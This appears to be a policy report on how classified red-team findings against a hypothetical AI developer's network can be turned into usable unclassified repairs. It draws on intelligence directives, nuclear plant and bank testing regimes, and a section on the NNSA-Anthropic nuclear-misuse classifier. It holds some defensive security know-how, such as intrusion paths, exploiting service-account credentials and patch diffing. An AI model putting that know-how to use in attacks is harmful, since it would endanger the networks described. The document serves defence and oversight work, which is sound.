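Rules govern the tearline that FBI agents wanted with each warning. *DNI Directive Promotes Use of "Tearline" Documents* (Aftergood, 2012) explains that the name comes from holding back the most sensitive part of a document so that readers can tear off the rest, literally or figuratively, and pass it on. Congress encouraged the practice in a 2004 law that called for guidelines to put information in its "most shareable form".

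The rules are in Directive 209, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, issued in September 2012 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets common policy for the US intelligence agencies. The directive was probably still in force in July 2026, when ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* listed it. But according to a notice above the list, the agencies' policies were "under review for compliance with Executive direction", so a company should check that the directive still applies before relying on it.

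### What the agencies owe each other

Under Directive 209, a tearline is a part of an intelligence report that gives the substance of a more secret version without identifying sensitive sources, methods or other operational information. More people may see it, but its classification is lower only "when possible", so the tearline of a Top Secret report may itself be Secret. An official could truthfully tell Wexcombe, the invented AI developer, that a tearline exists even though none of its engineers is allowed to read it, so the company has to ask for an unclassified one.

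Agencies only have to provide an unclassified tearline when they circulate unevaluated threat information that identifies particular Americans, targets, places or methods of attack. A tip that foreign hackers plan to attack Wexcombe would probably qualify. A test finding does not, because it isn't a tip and the testers have already confirmed it by breaking in.

The facts and judgments in a tearline must be consistent with the original. Writers may leave out information that identifies a source and related operational details, counterintelligence, covert action, anything a court order covers, and material from foreign governments or partners that comes with restrictions or from sensitive sources. They may also leave out sensitive compartmented information, the most tightly held kind of intelligence, and whatever an agency head exempts with the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence.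 These exemptions are broad enough that an official could withhold a harmless fact because it came from a compartmented report.

An agency that wants a tearline asks the originator, the agency that produced the report, and states who will read the tearline, why, and whether the request is routine or urgent. The originator should generally answer a routine request within seven calendar days and has 24 hours to answer an urgent one. A request is urgent only if there is an imminent or immediate threat to the country or its people. A request about an open hole in a company's network would probably be routine unless somebody was already using the hole.

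The requesting agency may propose its own wording. The originator must try to accommodate it, but nobody may use the wording until the originator approves it. An originator that refuses a tearline must give its reasons within the same time limits. The requester can appeal to the head of the originating agency, and agency heads can take an unresolved dispute to the Director of National Intelligence. This appeal process should be much quicker than a formal challenge to a classification marking, which can take months.

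Only intelligence agencies have these rights. Wexcombe cannot file a request or appeal a refusal, so it would need an agency such as the FBI to ask on its behalf.

### Whether the rules bind a red team

Directive 209 probably does not bind Wexcombe's testers, even though they work for the NSA, an intelligence agency. It covers parts of "an intelligence report or product", while a test report describes a break-in that the company invited. The directive would still apply to any intelligence the testers relied on. If they tried the backup channel because a CIA report described foreign spies using one, the NSA would have to ask the CIA for a tearline on that point.

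A later directive, ODNI's *Strengthen, Expand, and Diversify Intelligence Community Engagements* (January 2025), supports this reading. It directs agencies to use tearlines when they share information with companies, but excludes agencies' work with industry under "non-intelligence authorities" and the Defense Department's support for its own contractors. Helping a company defend its network looks more like either of those than like intelligence work. The White House's June memorandum lists red-team exercises separately from sharing threat intelligence, which also fits this reading.

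The Department of Defense's *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024) requires each part of the department to have a process for sending red-team findings and recommendations to everyone responsible for the repairs. Wexcombe would want the same process, but the rules cover only the department's own networks. Before these rules, Defense One (2020) quoted auditors who found that no organisation in the department was responsible for making sure anybody acted on red-team findings.

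Wexcombe therefore has no rule to rely on and should write its terms into the agreement for the test. It can borrow most of them from Directive 209: an unclassified version of each finding, the same deadlines, a right to propose wording, reasons for any refusal and a named official to hear appeals. Some people in government already have some of the skills needed to write unclassified versions. According to Defense One's *US intelligence agencies seek closer partnerships with private sector* (2024), the agencies were training a team to downgrade classified information for companies and building a library of cleared products.

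### Starting from the repair

If an official makes an unclassified version by deleting the secret words from the testers' account of the attack, the result is a story with holes in it, and the repair comes last. It is usually better to write a new text in four steps:

1. State what the engineer has to do, naming the machine, account or setting and describing how it should look afterwards.
2. Add the least evidence that lets the engineer find the problem and believe that it is real.
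3. Remove anything that points to the testers' tool or to the reason they knew where to look.
4. Send the text to the originator for approval.

Starting with the engineer's task follows the spirit of ODNI's 2017 Directive 208, *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products*. It lists five principles for intelligence analysis in order of importance. The first is to know the customer, including what information they need, how soon, and how highly classified it can be. When reports at several levels of classification give similar information with similar credibility, analysts should use the least classified one. A red team can do the same by citing a public description of a common technique instead of writing its own.

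The evidence has to help the engineer find the problem. The date, machine and search terms in a good FBI warning are a reasonable minimum. The evidence also has to be convincing, because a busy engineer gets many warnings and some are wrong. Records the company already holds are the most persuasive, as the Democratic National Committee's staff found with the phishing list.

Approval can hold up a report that is otherwise finished. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Better Reporting and Certification Processes Can Improve Red Teams' Effectiveness* (2012) found that the NSA's red team had produced complete reports but had not sent them to every part of the department that should have had them, because that required approval. Wexcombe should ask before the test who will approve the text and who will do it if that person is away. If the finding draws on another agency's secrets, that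 agency has to approve its part too.

### Two tests for a draft

Before the text goes for approval, the writer should check whether an engineer who knows the system could act on it, and whether a hostile reader could infer the method from it alone or combined with other releases. Testers are poor judges of both, because they know how the attack worked and can fill in the gaps without noticing.

To check that the draft is useful, they could give it to a cleared network administrator at the NSA who hasn't seen the original, and ask which machine to go to, what to change and how to tell when the job is done. Wexcombe's uncleared engineers can't test the draft, since nobody may show it to them until the originator has approved it. But they can send a blank form in advance, with a space for each detail they need. The form is also the best way for them to propose wording, since they aren't allowed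 to read the original report.

To check what the draft gives away, the testers could ask another colleague to guess from it how they got in. The colleague should have whatever a spy might have, such as a list of the products Wexcombe uses, the fixes their makers have published, any advice the NSA has sent to other companies and any earlier versions of the text. Pfaff and Ripley (2024), in *Unveiling Public Safety*, quote former intelligence officials who warned that adversaries "can sometimes work backward" from released intelligence to its source. If the NSA sends a vague text and then a fuller one after Wexcombe complains, a spy who has both can see which details officials had wanted to hide.

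Officials will probably take more care over the second check than the first because, according to Pfaff and Ripley, who both work in the intelligence community, officers often classify material "just to be on the safe side". Wexcombe would be wise to require the administrator's check in its agreement.

No wording for the remote-access flaw can pass both tests, because naming the setting that the engineers must change would reveal the flaw. Making the text vaguer would not help, so the NSA has to find a way to get the flaw repaired without describing it.

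### Three drafts of the service account finding

The service account finding is a better example of one that needs careful writing. Wexcombe's classification guide marks every part of it Unclassified, but suppose that the testers' Secret report describes it together with the break-in. The testers got through the remote-access server at 01:52 on 9 November. From there, they searched the shared drives and found the password of svc-evalsync, an account that a program uses to copy test results. At 02:31 they logged in with it and opened the dummy weights file. They had looked for this kind of account because a foreign hacking group does the same.

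A cautious official might release this:

> An account with excessive rights could expose sensitive files. Wexcombe should review its account permissions in line with good practice.

A spy learns nothing from this wording, but the engineer still has to guess which account to fix. Reports can also leave out what engineers need for reasons other than secrecy. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the Navy's red team had sent two reports with recommendations that did not match the findings. The team's commander considered a generic template more efficient because earlier tests had found similar problems. The Air Force's red team left 14 of its 28 findings out of one report as not significant enough. One of them was that information from a secret network was stored on an unclassified one.

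The organisations in that audit had failed to fix 15 of 59 vulnerabilities effectively. Some didn't know about the findings or couldn't work out a solution, while others lacked money or wrongly assumed that somebody had made the repair. These were military organisations, so reports can be hard to use even when testers don't have to write for uncleared readers.

A tester who wants to be helpful might write this instead:

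> At 01:52 on 9 November we entered through the remote-access server without a valid login. From there we found the password for the svc-evalsync account in a script, and at 02:31 we used it to open the dummy weights file. We looked for accounts of this kind because a foreign group we follow does so. Screenshots are attached. We recommend cutting the account's rights.

An engineer could start work on this at once, but it gives away the testers' way in and the fact that somebody is watching the foreign group. A usable version would be longer:

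> Repair the account svc-evalsync first, because it can open the dummy file that stands in for the weights. The account can read the whole storage area, so limit it to the results folder. Then change its password, which anyone with a staff login can read in the script "nightly-copy" on the engineering drive, and keep the new one in the password vault. On 16 November, between 14:05 and 14:20 UTC, testers with a Wexcombe laptop and an ordinary staff login found the password and opened the dummy file. The storage system's records show the login. Outsiders often steal staff logins, so the risk does not come only from employees. The testers did not try to open the real weights but think the account probably can. They checked 30 similar accounts and found this fault in one. To check the repair, log in as svc-evalsync and try to open the dummy file. The system should refuse.

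The table gives the reason for each change from the revealing draft to the usable one.

| Revealing draft | Usable draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entry at 01:52 through the remote-access server | Left out | A reader could guess which product the NSA can break, and an engineer could look up that minute in the server's logs |
| Login on 9 November | A repeat on 16 November from a Wexcombe laptop | The record of the original login shows that it came from the remote-access server |
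| The foreign group's habits | Left out | The group could learn that somebody is watching it |
| Screenshots | A pointer to Wexcombe's own records | A screenshot may show the testers' tools |
| "Cut the account's rights" | The folder the account needs, the exposed password and a way to check the repair | The engineer can tell when the job is finished |
| Nothing about the real weights or other accounts | What the testers did not try, and how many accounts they checked | The engineer can judge how far the problem extends |

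The testers need to repeat the login because of a gap in the classification guide. The guide marks Wexcombe's login records Unclassified, but a login record usually shows where the connection came from, so telling an engineer to look up the login of 9 November would lead them to the remote-access server. Repeating the step from an ordinary laptop creates a harmless record. The testers also have to add the repeat to the Secret report, or the two versions will not match.

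This does not remove the original record. A careful engineer would search the account's whole history, in case a real intruder had used it, and would find the 9 November login and its source. The official who approves the text has to decide whether the NSA can accept that. In a later test, the testers could avoid this by moving to an ordinary machine before using the account.

### How a sanitised finding misleads

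Removing secrets from a text, usually called sanitising, can mislead readers even when every remaining sentence is true. Directive 208 guards against one form of this by requiring the facts, judgments, confidence levels and language of probability in a sanitised analysis to match those in the classified original. Like Directive 209, it was not written for red-team reports, but a red team would do well to follow it.

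Suppose the Secret report states that nobody interrupted the copying of the dummy file through Wexcombe's backup channel, and that the testers conclude with moderate confidence that nobody monitors the channel. Each official who shortens this will be tempted to drop the confidence level, until the engineers read only that "nobody monitors the backup channel". The engineers then find an alarm that goes off only for much larger transfers. They may decide that the testers were wrong and doubt the other findings, when they should lower the alarm's threshold.

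Pfaff and Ripley advise agencies to keep critical caveats in the intelligence they release, because they lose credibility when a claim turns out to be wrong. For a red team, the most useful caveat is often the distinction between what the testers did and what they inferred. They opened the dummy file, but only inferred that the account could open the real weights.

Removing names can also make a single fault look like a general one, as the vague draft does. Conversely, if the testers had seen that a faulty template gave every new account the same rights, naming only svc-evalsync would lead the engineers to fix that account and leave the template alone. Stating how many accounts the testers checked and what they found prevents both mistakes without revealing anything about their tools.

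The order of repairs is harder to convey, because the reason for it may be classified. The testers put the service account first because someone outside the company had reached the dummy weights file from the internet in 39 minutes. Without that fact, the finding looks like a routine internal problem. Repeating the test from a company laptop makes this worse, since it suggests that only staff could exploit the account. An engineer with a long list of repairs might reasonably put this one near the bottom.

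The usable draft deals with this by giving a different reason that is also true, that the account leads straight to the file, and by pointing out that outsiders steal staff logins. The writer should not invent a reason, because it would contradict the original, and engineers who saw through it would have grounds to doubt the rest of the report.

Sometimes no true reason for a finding's priority is safe to release. The writer can then say that the reason has been left out, but a spy who reads that will know there is something to look for. Putting the same notice on every finding, stating that officials may have withheld some of the reasoning, would give less away. If someone at Wexcombe holds a clearance and has read the Secret report, they can tell the engineers to trust the order of repairs without explaining why.

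## Getting a weakness repaired while the technique stays secret

No wording can safely describe Wexcombe's remote-access flaw, so the NSA has to provide protection against it without describing it. Officials have five main ways to do this, some of which also suit ordinary findings when an originator is slow to approve a text.

### Showing the weakness again with public tools

Testers can attack the same weakness a second time with software that anybody can download, and base the unclassified finding on that attack alone. They work out what an attacker needs to reach the weakness, choose a public tool that provides it, and run the tool while the engineers watch. The engineers learn everything about the weakness and can run the tool themselves afterwards. The testers used a simple version of this method on 16 November, when they repeated the service account login from a Wexcombe laptop.

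Testers can still reveal that they had prior knowledge if they go straight to one account out of several thousand. They can instead run the tool over every service account, so that svc-evalsync turns up among the results. This takes longer but may find faults that the original attack missed. Alternatively, Wexcombe can hire a commercial firm for the second attack, with the NSA suggesting only that the firm look at what service accounts can open. The firm might miss svc-evalsync, so the NSA should be ready to tell it to keep looking.

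No public tool exploits an unpublished flaw, so testers can't demonstrate the remote-access flaw this way, but they can show what an attacker could do after exploiting it. Wexcombe gives them administrator rights on the remote-access server, as if they had already broken in, and they see how far they can get from there. Commercial testers call this an assumed breach. The engineers see that the server can reach the shared drives, and they close that path. The flaw remains, but an attacker who exploits it can reach much less. If the testers also start from two or three other machines, the exercise doesn't single out the remote-access server.

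### Pointing to the company's own logs

The testers can also tell the engineers where to look and let them find the evidence. During the attack, the testers note the time of each step, the machine involved and the log that should have recorded it. Afterwards an official approves a short pointer, such as "check what the backup server sent out between 03:10 and 03:40 on 9 November". The engineers read the log, work out what happened and write up the weakness in their own words, from their own records.

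This suits the backup channel well. The log shows which server sent the file, where it went and how big it was, which is nearly everything the engineers need. It reveals nothing about the NSA except that its testers did what Wexcombe asked.

With the remote-access flaw, the testers would lose control over how much the engineers learn. The log for the break-in might show a session that began without a login. A good engineer would suspect an unknown flaw and might send the log to the product's maker. The NSA would then have disclosed the flaw without deciding to. An official should read the log entries, and the ones around them, before approving a pointer, so Wexcombe has to share its logs first.

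Pointing engineers to a log is useless if the log doesn't exist. On the first day of the test, the testers could copy a file with an odd name and ask the engineers to find the record of it. If the engineers can't, Wexcombe can repair its logging before the real attack starts.

### Ordering a result

An official can tell the company what its network should look like after the repair without saying why. The instruction must include an end state, a deadline and a check that the engineers can run themselves. For the service account, the end state is that svc-evalsync can open only the results folder, though in this case the engineers can easily guess the reason.

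In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to find Kaspersky's antivirus software on their networks and to start removing it within about 90 days. DHS publicly cited the Russian company's ties to officials in Moscow and Russian laws that could force it to help the intelligence services. A month later *The New York Times* reported that the order had resulted from a secret tip from Israel, whose spies had broken into Kaspersky's systems and watched Russian hackers use its software to search for American secrets. Agencies could remove the software for the public reasons without knowing about the Israeli operation.

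Wexcombe is a private company and can refuse to remove the product. All its staff use the product to log in from home, so replacing it might take months and annoy everybody, and Wexcombe's executives would reasonably ask why. The request would also reveal the flaw almost as plainly as naming it. Wexcombe can't judge a replacement without knowing what was wrong with the old product, and a rival product built on the same code might have the same flaw.

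Asking for a broader result reveals less about the technique. The NSA could ask Wexcombe to ensure that an intruder who fully controls any internet-facing server still can't reach the area where the weights are stored. Wexcombe's engineers would recognise that as ordinary good practice, and they could check it with an assumed-breach test. This change limits the harm from the flaw but doesn't fix it, and engineers who don't know that somebody has already used the flaw to get in may put the work off.

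### Having the maker issue a patch

Only a product's maker can permanently remove a flaw in it. The NSA tells the maker what the flaw is and how to reproduce it, and the maker publishes a fix to all its customers, including Wexcombe. The maker doesn't need the NSA's software or an account of the test. Wexcombe learns that a product it uses had a flaw, though not necessarily that the testers exploited the flaw.

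The NSA loses more by this route than by any other, because every foreign ministry that runs the product gets the fix too. A vague announcement does little to hide the flaw, since specialists routinely compare a program before and after an update to see what changed. The NSA may therefore refuse, as the government weighs whether to reveal flaws it could use itself, and Wexcombe might never learn of the refusal. The agency does sometimes disclose flaws openly. In January 2020, Microsoft credited the NSA with reporting a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates.

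Wexcombe's classification guide creates a smaller obstacle. If the guide keeps the flaw secret until a fix is out, the maker's engineers, who are probably uncleared, can't read about the flaw they have to fix. The guide should let the NSA tell the maker about the flaw before then.

A patch takes weeks or months to write, and customers often take longer to install it. Microsoft patched a Windows flaw in March 2017, reportedly after the NSA warned the company that someone had stolen the agency's tool for exploiting it. The thieves published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread through machines whose owners hadn't installed the patch. Wexcombe should limit what the remote-access server can reach while it waits for the maker's patch, then install the patch on the day it appears.

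### Letting a cleared provider do the blocking

The government can give its secrets to a company that already holds clearances and let that company protect Wexcombe. DHS set up Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS) on this model in 2013. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, passes sensitive and classified information to accredited service providers, which use it to defend their customers' networks (CISA, 2021). The customer's traffic passes through the provider, which blocks whatever matches a secret indicator. For example, the provider can block access to particular malicious domain names, according to DHS's 2016 web page *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)*.

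Customers buy protection without seeing the indicators. CISA's *Detection and Prevention*, a page from January 2021, describes the programme as "not a threat feed". By then any organisation based in the United States could join, so a US AI developer would have qualified. DHS had earlier described the service as open only to critical infrastructure companies that the government had validated.

Few providers seem to have taken part, perhaps because accreditation is demanding. When the satellite company Viasat joined, HSToday named AT&T and Lumen as the existing providers.

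The programme's current status is unclear. CISA has archived its page *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)* with content that may not reflect current programmes. It may have closed ECS, changed it or merely stopped updating the page, so a company would have to ask. The agency also runs a newer programme of shared services for critical infrastructure, which Congress ordered in the 2023 financial year. CISA (2025) describes these services as commercial, so they probably don't replace secret indicators. The NSA offers domain-name filtering to defence contractors, and the White House's June memorandum mentions similar technical support for AI developers.

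Even a thriving ECS would suit Wexcombe's findings poorly. Its indicators describe known malicious activity, such as a domain that hackers use, so they would stop an intruder from sending the weights to a known bad address but not to a new one. To cover the remote-access flaw, the NSA would have to write an indicator for its own attack and give it to the telephone companies that provide the service. They might be unable to apply it, because remote-access products encrypt their traffic and a provider outside the network sees little more than addresses and volumes. Using an indicator can also reveal it. A spy who already knew the flaw could buy the service through a front company and attack their own server. If the provider blocked the attack, the spy would learn that the US government also knew about the flaw.

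### What the nuclear agency gave Anthropic

The best public example of officials turning classified testing into a protection that uncleared staff could build concerns the misuse of an AI model rather than network security. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after US nuclear weapons, spent a year testing, in a secure environment, whether Anthropic's Claude models could help someone develop a nuclear weapon.

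In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the NNSA had given it a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to read it. Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as worrying or harmless.

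Anthropic and the NNSA then had to check the classifier, but Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations and the NNSA couldn't share what it knew about nuclear weapons. So Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA, generated hundreds more, ran them through the classifier and sent back the results. The NNSA checked whether each label was right, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

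In that test the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were right overall. Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were worrying. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts in total, so roughly 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless nuclear conversations would still have about a one in five chance of flagging none of those 80, so the perfect score is weaker evidence of a low false-positive rate than it looks.

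Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, and it wrongly flagged people who were discussing news from the Middle East. A second system that reviews flagged conversations together classified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. The company published no error rates for real traffic.

The list seems to be close to the limit of what the NNSA will share. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 states that the agency shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" and that Anthropic doesn't publish the results. That makes it hard to answer Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who calls the project security theatre. She argues that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. A model might still help by assembling public information, but outsiders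 can't see whether the NNSA found that it did.

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. The forum now has a group working on AI and nuclear risks, but the forum says in *AI-Nuclear Workstream* that it will publish material only after experts have reviewed it.

The partnership's future became doubtful in February 2026. PBS reported that President Trump had told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has sections on chemical and biological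 risks but none on nuclear ones, though the company may have moved the subject elsewhere. Whatever happened to the partnership, Anthropic still has the list and the classifier, but a company that relied on a provider's secret indicators would lose its protection when the arrangement ended.

Wexcombe and the NSA could copy the NNSA's division of labour, in which the agency supplies signs to look for and grades the company's work, and the company builds the defence. But a network with one way in left open isn't much safer than before, whereas a classifier is useful even if it catches only 95% of worrying prompts. The NNSA's approach probably suits the backup channel best, because an alarm for suspicious transfers is a kind of classifier. The NSA could supply invented transfers for Wexcombe to test the alarm on.

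### What outsiders can infer from a repair

A repair can reveal the secret technique even if nobody leaks it, because a foreign service may be watching the company's network from outside. The Allies faced this problem in the Second World War with Ultra, their name for intelligence from German and Italian messages that British codebreakers at Bletchley Park deciphered. If the enemy had noticed that British bombers kept finding Axis convoys, they might have changed their ciphers.

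Commanders therefore needed a cover source, some other way they could have learned the same thing. In the Mediterranean, the British often sent an aircraft over a convoy that Ultra had already located, and attacked only after the aircraft's crew and the ships had seen each other. The enemy then assumed the aircraft had found the convoy. The crew usually didn't know why they were searching that patch of sea. When the British couldn't arrange cover, they sometimes had to let a target go.

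Cover stories became less convincing the more often the Allies used them. In 1943 the US Navy used Ultra to hunt the German submarines that refuelled others at remote meeting points in the Atlantic, and the British Admiralty worried that finding so many of them in empty ocean would reveal that the Allies were reading German ciphers. The Germans investigated their ciphers more than once but wrongly concluded that they were secure.

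The aircraft's real sighting gave the navy its own reason to attack, and testers can likewise create a true reason for a repair. An official shouldn't invent one. For example, an assumed-breach test at Wexcombe gives the company its own reason to isolate the remote-access server. The table shows what an outsider could see after each of Wexcombe's repairs, and a true reason that would explain it.

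| Repair | What an outsider could see | Cover |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the service account's rights | Nothing, unless they are already inside | A review of all service accounts |
| Monitor the backup channel | Nothing, until they try to use it | A new alarm for all large transfers |
| Isolate the remote-access server | Nothing from outside; an intruder on the server would notice | The assumed breach |
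| Replace the remote-access product | A new login page | The end of the old contract, if it really is ending |
| Install the maker's patch | A new version number, and the patch itself | The maker's regular updates |

Replacing the product is the most visible repair Wexcombe can make by itself. A watcher who saw the login page change two weeks after government testers left would wonder why, and if several AI developers changed theirs in the same month, the pattern would be easy to notice. The company could wait for its contract to end, but until then the flaw would stay open to anyone else who has found it. Isolating the server quickly and replacing the product later is probably the better compromise.

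### Checking the repair

Before the retest, the engineers send the testers evidence of their changes, such as the service account's new list of permissions. The testers start with a check they can explain, which for this account is the one in the usable draft. Wexcombe's staff can watch the check, repeat it and learn from it if it fails.

The testers can then try the original attack as well and report the result in words agreed beforehand, perhaps "closed", "partly closed" or "open". Wexcombe then learns whether the repair worked without learning what the testers tried. The testers should use a different address and a different starting point from the first time, in case the engineers have blocked them without repairing the weakness. They also need to check that the service was running, because an attack on a server that is down for maintenance will fail even if the weakness is still there.

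Running a secret tool at Wexcombe again could expose it, because the engineers have probably improved their logging since the first test and the network may now record an attack that it missed before. For the remote-access flaw, the NSA can avoid this risk by installing the patched product in its own laboratory and attacking it there. The testers then only have to confirm the version number at Wexcombe. If Wexcombe is relying on settings instead of a patch, it can send the NSA a copy of them to reproduce in the laboratory.

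Short answers also leak information if the company can ask for enough of them. Suppose the remote-access product has 1,000 settings and one of them blocks the flaw. Engineers who changed half of the settings and asked for a retest would learn which half contained the one that mattered, and they could find it in about ten rounds. Few engineers would bother, but a spy among them might. The NSA can prevent this by limiting the number of retests and running them at fixed times, after Wexcombe has finished a whole set of repairs. The service account and the backup channel involve no secrets, so Wexcombe can have as many retests of those as it wants.

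If the answer is "open" with no explanation, the engineers still don't know how to fix the weakness. The NSA must then either tell Wexcombe more or leave the hole open, so the agreement for the test should set out what happens next. For an account or an alarm, the NSA can give another demonstration with public tools. For the remote-access flaw, it may have to go to the maker after all, or explain the problem in confidence to somebody at Wexcombe.

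## Sharing test results as protected but unclassified information

An official can explain a weakness in confidence without marking it Secret, because governments also restrict some unclassified information. A law, regulation or contract limits who may read it. Readers sometimes have to pass a background check, but they don't need a clearance. US nuclear plants and European banks have handled test results this way for years. Outsiders stage attacks on a private company under a government authority's oversight, and the company's uncleared employees read the results.

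### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

Private companies own most US nuclear power plants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses them. Each plant must be able to defeat the "design-basis threat", an agreed description of an attacking force, its equipment and its tactics. The NRC checks this every three years in a force-on-force inspection. Its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how these inspections worked in 2025.

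Inspectors first walk the site, study where the guards stand and play out attacks on a model of the plant. They then write attack scenarios aimed at suspected weak points, with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. A mock adversary force tries to reach and pretend to destroy enough safety equipment that its loss would damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool. One team of guards tries to stop the attack while another continues normal security. Electronic equipment simulates the weapons and explosives. If the exercise exposes a serious gap, the plant can add temporary protection while it works on a permanent repair.

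In 2025 the NRC carried out 18 of these inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a factory that processes highly enriched uranium. Three exercises were cancelled because of bad weather and a lapse in federal funding. Of the 33 that went ahead, the NRC rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In a marginal exercise, the guards prevent the worst outcome, but only after the attackers reach some of the equipment. In an ineffective one, the plant fails to show that it can carry out its approved defence plan.

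These results look far better than those of the 1990s. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, a blog post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that criticises the NRC, reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 couldn't stop the mock attackers, even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand. The two sets of results may not measure the same thing, since the NRC now judges how well a plant carries out its approved strategy. The scenarios are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the plants have improved or the exercises have become easier. They also can't tell why every ineffective exercise since 2018 led only to findings that the NRC rated as having very low security significance.

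### Who may read about a plant's weaknesses

Test results can be shared this way as Safeguards Information, a legal category based on the Atomic Energy Act. The eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (10 CFR part 73) lists what the category covers, including security plans, alarm layouts, the size and arrival times of response forces, and any part of an inspection report that reveals an uncorrected weakness. The category excludes classified information. Every document containing Safeguards Information must carry a warning that leaking it can bring civil and criminal penalties.

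To read Safeguards Information, an employee normally needs three things:

- a need to know
- an FBI check of their criminal history
- a background check, or another method the NRC approves, showing that they are trustworthy and reliable

The company takes the employee's fingerprints for the FBI and must explain how to correct a mistake in the record. According to the eCFR, the company doesn't have to fingerprint someone again if they return within a year and their earlier access ended on good terms. Nobody has to sponsor the employee for a clearance.

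Citizenship isn't among the stated conditions for access, which would matter a great deal to an AI developer with many foreign engineers. But an FBI check probably reveals little about someone who arrived in the country last year, so the decision to grant access would have to rely more on the background check.

Plant staff who meet these conditions can read about the attackers as well as the defences, because Safeguards Information includes the document that sets out the adversary's characteristics and the accompanying guidance. The NRC doesn't want terrorists to know exactly what force a plant can resist, but it has no reason to hide this from the staff who must defend the plant.

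The protection can loosen after a repair, but before anyone discloses the corrected weakness, the rule calls for an assessment that includes the effect on other plants with similar security systems. A rule like that would suit the AI industry, where several developers may use the same remote-access product and repair it at different speeds.

### What the public learns

The public can see how many exercises took place, how many the plants failed, and whether a plant's security findings were of very low significance or more serious. The NRC withholds the details of the more serious findings. Congress receives a separate, nonpublic enclosure with more about each finding.

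The NRC must by law report to Congress in both classified and unclassified form, but it told Congress in its covering letter for 2025 that it had no classified information to report. A year of mock attacks on nuclear plants, planned with the help of special forces, apparently produced no results that the agency needed to classify. Other years may differ, but this is good evidence that an authority can test a sensitive site thoroughly and still tell uncleared staff what it found.

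Restricted handling also works for computer weaknesses. Cybersecurity inspections produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025. The details of the findings were in an enclosure marked "Official Use Only—Security-Related Information" rather than Safeguards Information, which mostly concerns physical protection.

After the 2026 to 2028 inspection cycle, the NRC plans to hand much of the testing to the plants and watch a single exercise that each plant runs itself. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), the staff paper that asked the commissioners to approve revisions, cites the president's 2025 order to reform the agency. A company that runs its own test has no trouble sharing the results with its staff, but it has an incentive to make the test easy.

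### Keeping a bank's defenders in the dark

Banks keep their tests secret from most of their own staff until the attack is over. Britain's financial regulators have run a testing scheme called CBEST since 2014. A bank hires two accredited private firms, one to study who might attack it and how, and the other to carry out the attack on its live systems. The process usually takes nine to twelve months.

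The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the guide for participants, limits knowledge of the test within the bank being tested to a control group. Its members are a few senior people at the top of the chain for handling security incidents, usually plus one expert for each system under test. The group's coordinator must get the regulator's approval to add or remove members. If knowledge of the test leaks, or the group suspects that it has, the group must tell the regulator immediately. The Bank of England also advises the group to choose a code name unrelated to the tested bank's name and use it in every message and document.

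The European Union has similar rules under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on how financial firms withstand cyberattacks and computer failures. Large banks must undergo a test at least every three years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's note *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA*. The European Central Bank (ECB) had already developed a voluntary testing framework, TIBER-EU, which it now offers as a handbook for the compulsory tests (ECB, 2025).

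Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), only the control team, the bank's board, the testers, the firm that studies the threats and the authority may know about the test. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance for control teams, the authority's test manager must approve the control team's members. Under the regulation, the attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the defenders learn that it was a test only when it ends.

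This secrecy keeps the test realistic, because defenders who expect an attack watch more closely. Wexcombe would have the same problem if the engineers who will receive the findings helped to prepare for the test, since they would know it was coming. A small control group could instead choose the recipients, settle the classification guide with the NSA and fill in the form that lists the details each repair needs. Checking in advance that the logs work is more likely to reveal the test, but the group could do it as part of an ordinary audit.

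### What the regulator receives

After a test attack, a bank's defenders learn nearly everything about it. Under the EU rules, the testers have four weeks to write a report, which the control team passes to the defenders. The report must list the techniques that worked and those that failed, the root cause of each successful attack, and the recommended repairs in order of priority. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the testers and defenders replay it together, and each side shows what it did.

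A bank's regulator may see less of the test results than the bank does. The Bank of England tells banks to remove staff names, internet addresses, system names, configuration details and command lines from a report before sharing it, although it also warns against unnecessary redaction. Authorities in the EU can ask for reports without sensitive information, which includes anything an attacker could readily use. A regulator can judge whether a bank is managing its risks without these details, and leaving them out means the regulator can't leak them. In an NSA test of Wexcombe, by contrast, the agency would hold the full account and the company would get a trimmed one.

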